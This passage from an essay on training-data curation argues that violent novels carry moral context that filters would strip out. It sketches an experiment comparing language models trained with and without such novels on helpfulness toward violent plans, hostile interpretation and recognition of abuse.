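Violent novels also differ from 4chan posts in the context they give to harm, which could matter a great deal. A crime novel has a murderer, but it usually also has a grieving family and a detective who wants justice. Filtering out the novel removes the family and the detective along with the murderer. The results from Maini and colleagues suggest that the context around harmful material can matter as much as its presence, and many novels already provide some of the context that those researchers had to add. A filter that counts violent acts, as Gerbner's coders did, would treat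 a novel that condemns a murder the same as one that celebrates it.

A direct test would replace the violent novels in one model's training data with equally long peaceful ones and leave another model's data alone. Both models would get the same post-training, and each version would be trained several times. The researchers would then measure how often each assistant helps with a violent plan, whether it interprets an ambiguous shove as an attack, and how well it recognises abuse in a user's account of a relationship. The General Aggression Model predicts that the model trained without violent novels would help with violent plans less often and be less likely to interpret the shove as an attack. If Li and colleagues are right, that model would also be worse at recognising abuse, and its remaining hostility would be harder to remove.
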